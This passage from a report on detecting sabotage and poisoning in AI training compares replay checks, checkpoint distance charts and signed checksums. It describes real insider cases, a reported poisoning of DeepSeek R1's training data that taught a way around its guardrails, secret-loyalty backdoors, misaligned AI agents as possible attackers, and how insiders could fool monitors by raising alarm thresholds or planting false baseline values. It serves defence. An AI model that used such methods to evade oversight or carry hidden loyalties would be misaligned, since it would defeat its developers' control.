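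The proven guarantee is also weaker than the formula. In the worst case, an attacker finds an altered update that leaves the sketch and the optimizer state unchanged, so only the comparison of one random weight can reveal it. If the alteration affects 1% of the weights, the chance of catching that step falls from 1% to 0.01%. Training on different data would normally change the sketch and most of the weights, so this case mainly concerns deliberate edits.

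Restarts are another weak point. The proof counts any run that stops early as rejected, since an attacker could otherwise stop whenever the program chose to repeat an altered step and then try again. A large training job can't follow this rule, because hardware failures stop it many times a day. It would need a way to resume without letting an insider try again, such as sending each record to a separate system before the program decides whether to repeat the step.

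### Rounding differences

Two honest computations of the same step can give slightly different weights because computers round, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and the number of GPUs.

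A verifier can allow for this by accepting small differences, but poisoned data can cause differences that are just as small. Suppose the gradients of the 1,024 sequences in a Pythia batch have equal lengths and point in unrelated directions. Replacing one sequence with a poisoned one then changes the average gradient by about 4% of its length (√2/√1,024). A verifier who accepts differences of up to 5% would miss the replacement. The 92% in the table therefore applies only if repeated steps agree almost exactly.

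Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for a tolerance. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights using software that fixes the order of every addition and the way each operation rounds, so any step gives the same bits on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor. They published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each verify a small part of the run. But training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with standard software, and computing the hashes reduced the speed by a further 22% on the full cluster.

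A developer who repeats steps on the same hardware can avoid most of this overhead. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) list a slowdown of only 2% for a system that guarantees identical results when the setup is identical. Their own method also works across AMD and Nvidia chips and different numbers of GPUs, because it computes sums exactly and their order no longer matters. It slowed 4-bit training of models with 8 to 14 billion weights by 12% to 61% on larger inputs, though they checked for identical results in runs of only 200 steps. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the trainer logs rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can copy them.

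Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace replay. But in *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider the computation needed to prove a large language model's full training prohibitive. They instead prove how well a finished checkpoint predicts texts an auditor chooses. Proving the main operations of a 13B model takes about two minutes, but the proof doesn't show what data the model trained on.

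### Replay compared with distance charts

| | Distance chart | Random replay |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | About ten minutes on one GPU per checkpoint for a 7B model | Up to 19% more training time in tests, repeating 1% of steps |
| False alarms | About 30% of honest Pythia-length runs with three-sigma limits, under ideal assumptions | None from ordinary variation if results are identical, but hardware faults can cause them |
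| Rounding differences | Little effect, because the chart compares saved files | Require matching hardware, a tolerance or slower software |
| What the developer has to trust | The saved files and the runs that set the limits | The declared data and code, and the recording program |

The biggest advantage of replay is that a loss spike, a new learning rate or a planned change of data doesn't cause an alarm, as long as the trainer declares it, because the repeated step goes through the same change. A mismatch also identifies a particular step, which makes it easier to investigate.

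Exact replay can still raise an alarm when there is no sabotage. While training Gemini 2.5, Google confirmed about one hardware fault in every 6,700 steps. If such faults went uncorrected in a run of 143,000 steps, replaying 1% of the steps would hit at least one fault in about one run in five. The rate would probably be lower on a smaller cluster. Repeating the step on other chips would usually show whether a fault caused the alarm, but a saboteur could try to pass off a deliberate change as a fault.

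Computing distances between checkpoints requires only the checkpoints, but verifying a training step by replay also requires the exact batch, the code and enough hardware to run the model. For a model like the K2 Team's largest, repeating 1% of the first stage would mean 4,500 steps of about 34 million tokens each. Training Witnesses keeps costs down by running on the trainer's own machines, but this puts the recording program within an insider's reach. It relies on disguised code that Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge or modify. Running the checks on separate machines controlled by another team would reduce this risk.

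A developer could also combine the two methods by repeating a random sample of steps plus any interval with an unusual distance. The random sample can catch scattered additions that a chart would miss, and the chart makes the developer more likely to notice a brief but large disturbance. Both could still miss a short burst of poison that barely changes the distance.

### Poison in the declared data

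Replay confirms that the trainer used the declared data and code, but not that either is safe. Every repeated step will still match if the developer unknowingly collected poisoned documents from the web, if an insider poisoned the dataset before the trainer committed to it, or if the approved training code contains a malicious change. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit has a similar limit, since it does not eliminate biases from the model. Replay is therefore most useful against an insider who can interfere with the run but can't alter the approved inputs.

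Inspecting the declared data is therefore still necessary, and experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that examples that seem harmless individually can together create a backdoor. The record does help after someone finds a backdoor, because Training Witnesses lets a verifier search it for a particular passage. A developer who has identified the poisoned text could find the first batch that contained it and return to a checkpoint from before that step. This would date the poisoning far more reliably than a change-point test or a jump in attack success.

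## Recorded sabotage and assessments of the insider threat

Researchers have tested replay and distance charts on attacks they staged themselves, but few real cases of deliberate interference with training are publicly known. The best-known case took place in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that ByteDance said its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected. Social media posts had claimed that the sabotage disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses, but ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. According to a company notice described in Shenzhen Daily's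 *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024), the intern tampered with the project in June and July out of frustration over resource allocation. The intern denied the accusation repeatedly and blamed another intern.

ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, TechNode (2024) reported. The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the larger claim and the demand for an apology, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which reviewed a copy of the ruling, reported that it also made him forfeit his wages, according to iFeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. It is unclear from the news reports which technical allegations the court accepted.

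The two sides still disagree about what happened. In a podcast in October 2026, the former intern said he had used a program to stop or stall another intern's jobs about five times in ten days. He denied poisoning anything. On the same day, former colleagues published a document alleging almost five months of tampering, from March to the end of July 2024. They say it began with a small image-generation project and moved to Goku, a much larger video-generation project. iFeng checked the public profiles of three people who vouched for the document by name and found that two were joint first authors on the Goku paper. This supports their identity but not their allegations. The former intern had not answered the allegations by mid-October.

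### Would a checkpoint monitor have helped?

Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) summarises the colleagues' claims that Goku's loss spiked frequently, that runs which had lasted days began to fail within hours, and that the team had to discard checkpoints that had taken weeks to produce. The engineers knew something was wrong, but they spent more than two months looking for the cause in the hardware and software. A distance chart might have given them another symptom, but loss spikes and hardware faults also occur in runs that nobody has sabotaged.

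Some of the alleged changes would also have been hard to see in a chart. The image project used text features, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a caption. The colleagues say the tampering mixed noise into these features and then restored their original norm. For example, noise might turn the feature (3, 4), with a norm of 5, into (8, −6), with a norm of 10. Halving this gives (4, −3), which has a norm of 5 again but is at right angles to the original feature. A monitor that checked only the norm would not detect the change, although the caption's meaning would be lost.

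Another alleged change enlarged the gradients while sending normal gradient norms to the team's dashboard. Distances between saved checkpoints could have provided a check independent of the dashboard. But AdamW, the optimizer named in the account, divides each gradient by its usual size, so the distances would increase only until the estimate of that size adjusted.

The colleagues also describe code that occasionally reversed the optimizer's updates on particular machines. Like the flipped signs in *SciCheck*, this would not show up in the length of the steps. In many large runs, however, several machines hold copies of the same weights and should apply identical updates, so comparing the copies would expose a machine that had drifted from the others. The comparison would need no reference run, because the other copies show what the weights should be at that step, but it works only for weights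 stored on more than one machine.

The team eventually made the discovery by inspecting files. On 30 July 2024, a member investigating a faulty machine found that its copy of PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, had been altered. Login records showed that only the intern and the machine's owners had logged in. The next day, the team found what they describe as sabotage code in the intern's personal directory. Neither iFeng nor Huxiu mentions any comparison of checkpoints.

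A routine comparison of every machine's software with an approved copy could have revealed the alterations much earlier. According to Huxiu, the sabotage code also restored the files' original modification dates. That would defeat a check of the files' dates, but not of their contents. An anonymous open letter, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, adds that the changes were in software containers that the team's version-control system did not track.

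The image project recovered after its lead researcher downloaded a fresh copy of the language model and restricted access to it. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) places the noise in that model's weights, whereas the other Huxiu article places it in the features. If the weights had been altered, comparing the file with the published original would have revealed the change immediately.

The anonymous letter also accuses the intern of altering colleagues' finished models. A check on saved checkpoints would suit this allegation best, but it remains unproven. The letter doesn't give the size of the weight changes, so readers can't tell whether they would have stood out in a distance chart.

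### A deletion and an outside poisoning

A later prosecution in Beijing was for deleting models and data rather than secretly tampering with them. ITHome's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that in September 2024 an engineer used an old login to enter a server cluster that his department no longer had permission to use. He started a command that deleted another department's models and training data, then went home. Operations staff noticed the problem, traced it to his computer and stopped the command after more than 17 hours, by which time it had affected about 89 terabytes of data. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison, and a court rejected his appeal in June 2026.

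A checkpoint monitor might have detected the missing files, but a simple inventory would have too. Cancelling the old login would have prevented this deletion, and keeping protected backups would have limited the damage.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which an outsider poisoned training data. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model a way around its safety guardrails. The case became public because the researcher wrote about it. There is no public record of how the text affected R1's checkpoints, so it is unclear whether a monitor could have detected the poisoning.

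These cases differ from unauthorised changes to a deployed chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Changing the prompt does not alter the weights, so comparing checkpoints cannot reveal the change.

### Who could interfere, and when

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers because these states have strong motives, large budgets and experience of sabotaging other technologies. They rate insiders as moderately likely. Legal penalties deter insiders, but their legitimate access makes an attack easier, and foreign intelligence services can recruit them. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. They treat criminals as a low priority because stealing a model or demanding a ransom pays better than poisoning one.

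An attacker's access largely determines which stage of training they can poison. An outsider can poison pretraining data by publishing text, but can't control whether the text passes the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires an insider. Such an attack may be more likely to succeed, because the insider can study the filters and because developers may check this data less carefully.

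The report recommends four layers of defence: securing the infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the model, and restricting what a deployed model can do. It argues that none is sufficient alone. A calculation in the report shows why data filters need support from the other layers. If an attack needs 287,000 poisoned tokens and a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned tokens, the attacker has to supply 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. If it removed 1% of that text, the developer would lose about a trillion tokens.

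Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to run automated tests of the model's behaviour and internal workings at every checkpoint. They don't expect behavioural tests alone to find backdoors, which fits the experiments in which poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, ranks defences more explicitly. Its main concern is a secret loyalty, meaning that a model covertly works for a particular person or group. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. The agenda describes three levels of security:

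| Level | Audit of the trained model | Protection against swaps | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | yes | yes | yes |
| Plan B | yes | yes | no |
| Plan C | yes | no | no |

Forethought suspects that leading developers are currently at Plan C. At that level, the easiest attack is probably to fine-tune a disloyal model and substitute it for the one that passed the audit, without poisoning any data. Forethought considers Plan A the best long-term solution, but would give about 55% of additional research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. It favors Plan B because companies may not have a full data record in time if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Plan C gets little because better machine-learning techniques can't stop someone from replacing the model file.

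Neither document proposes an alarm on the distance between successive checkpoints. The nearest idea in Forethought's agenda is to test a deployed model using KL divergence. A developer would train a smaller model to imitate the original on data without the secret password, then check whether their outputs differ more when the password is present. Both documents emphasize swaps and data records, but this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would be, because Banerjee and Aarne cite the Forethought agenda and thank its author for feedback.

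### Matching the check to the interference

The cases and assessments suggest using different checks for different kinds of interference.

| Interference | Check most likely to reveal it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public documents | Data screening and tests of the model | Harmless-looking text and unknown triggers |
| Undeclared data added during training | Replay of random steps from the data record | Short bursts |
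| Altered gradients, settings or software | Comparison of each machine's software and settings with approved copies, and replay on a clean machine | Malicious changes that somebody has approved |
| Swapped or edited checkpoint | Signed checksum | Changes made before signing |
| Slowed or degraded training | Speed and loss compared with earlier or smaller runs, plus login records | Effects that resemble ordinary faults |
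| Deleted models or data | File inventory and protected backups | Work since the last backup |

To detect altered software, the replay has to run on a separately installed system. If both runs use the same altered library, they will make the same wrong update and their results will match.

For each of these, another check is a better first step than a distance chart. The chart could still reveal a large change that the other checks missed, such as approved code that makes updates much larger. It could also help the team decide which part of the run to replay.

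### Signed checksums

A checksum is a hash of a file, like the fingerprints that replay schemes record. SHA-256, a standard method, produces a 256-bit checksum. The developer computes the checksum when saving a checkpoint and signs it with a secret key. Before anyone loads the file, a program recomputes the checksum and verifies the signature with the matching public key.

An unchanged file always gives the same checksum, so ordinary variation in training cannot cause a false alarm, as it does on a distance chart. Only damaged storage or a mistake in the records can cause one. A given replacement file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original checksum by accident. Checksums work equally well however similar the two models are, so they also catch a replacement that an insider fine-tuned from the last genuine checkpoint.

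Signing takes very little storage. The fingerprints for all 450,000 steps in the first training stage of the K2 Team's largest model would take up 14 megabytes. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model itself occupies 750 gigabytes, and copies from all those steps would fill about 340 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne see this storage problem in keeping a complete history of a model.

A checksum shows only that a file has not changed since somebody signed it. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a model in training has no stable fingerprint to compare with, because every update changes the weights. If poisoned data or altered code changes the model before the next save, the system will sign the result as usual. Checking whether legitimate training could have produced one checkpoint from the previous one still requires replaying the training between them or, less reliably, measuring the distance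 between them.

Legitimate processing also changes the fingerprint. The K2 Team averaged four checkpoints before starting its next stage, and developers often convert weights to a smaller number format. Each of these operations needs a new signed record that identifies the original files and the program that processed them. Otherwise an insider could claim that a swapped file came from a routine conversion.

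A fingerprint computed from the weights in memory before saving can also reveal a failed save. Such a fingerprint would have shown whether a bad save caused the abnormal Pythia 1B checkpoint at step 116,000.

### Protecting the monitor from insiders

An insider who can edit the monitor may not need to disguise the tampering. Raising the alarm limit from three to four standard deviations cuts the chance of catching a one-off spike with an expected size of three standard deviations from 50% to 16%. The chart would look normal afterwards, and the insider could defend the change as a way to reduce false alarms.

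Changing the baseline can be even less conspicuous. Suppose a developer calibrates a chart on 25 distances with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the upper limit at 1.15. Adding one false distance of 1.30 raises the mean to 1.01 and the standard deviation to 0.077. The limit is now 1.24, so a later jump to 1.20 would not trigger an alarm.

The training team should not control the monitor's thresholds, reference runs or logs. A separate team could compute the distances directly from saved checkpoints instead of accepting numbers from the training program. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend using storage that nobody can overwrite and requiring several people to approve any change. The same rules would suit the monitor's records. The training team also should not have access to the signing key, since an insider who holds it can sign a replacement checkpoint.

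An outside organisation could keep copies of the fingerprints without receiving the model. If the developer sends each fingerprint as soon as it saves the checkpoint, even someone who controls all the company's records cannot change the history unnoticed. This protection matters most against senior staff. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives can often override security controls and influence internal reviews.

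Keeping the tests secret also helps, because an attacker who knows them can practise evading them. The ByteDance intern reportedly attended the meetings where colleagues discussed what they would check next, and the former colleagues believe he used this information to avoid detection. Forethought suggests restricting access to some details of a company's audits. But secret thresholds are easier to change without anyone noticing. To prevent this, a developer can combine the thresholds with a long random number and send the fingerprint of the result to an outside organisation. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the thresholds, but an auditor who later receives the thresholds and the random number can use it to confirm that the thresholds haven't changed.

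Banerjee and Aarne note that dividing knowledge of data filters between teams slows the work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system. They also recommend planting known malicious examples to test whether the filters still catch them. A security team could similarly test a checkpoint monitor by occasionally giving it an altered copy of a checkpoint without telling its operators. If the monitor missed a change it had previously caught, the team would know to check whether someone had altered the monitor's settings.
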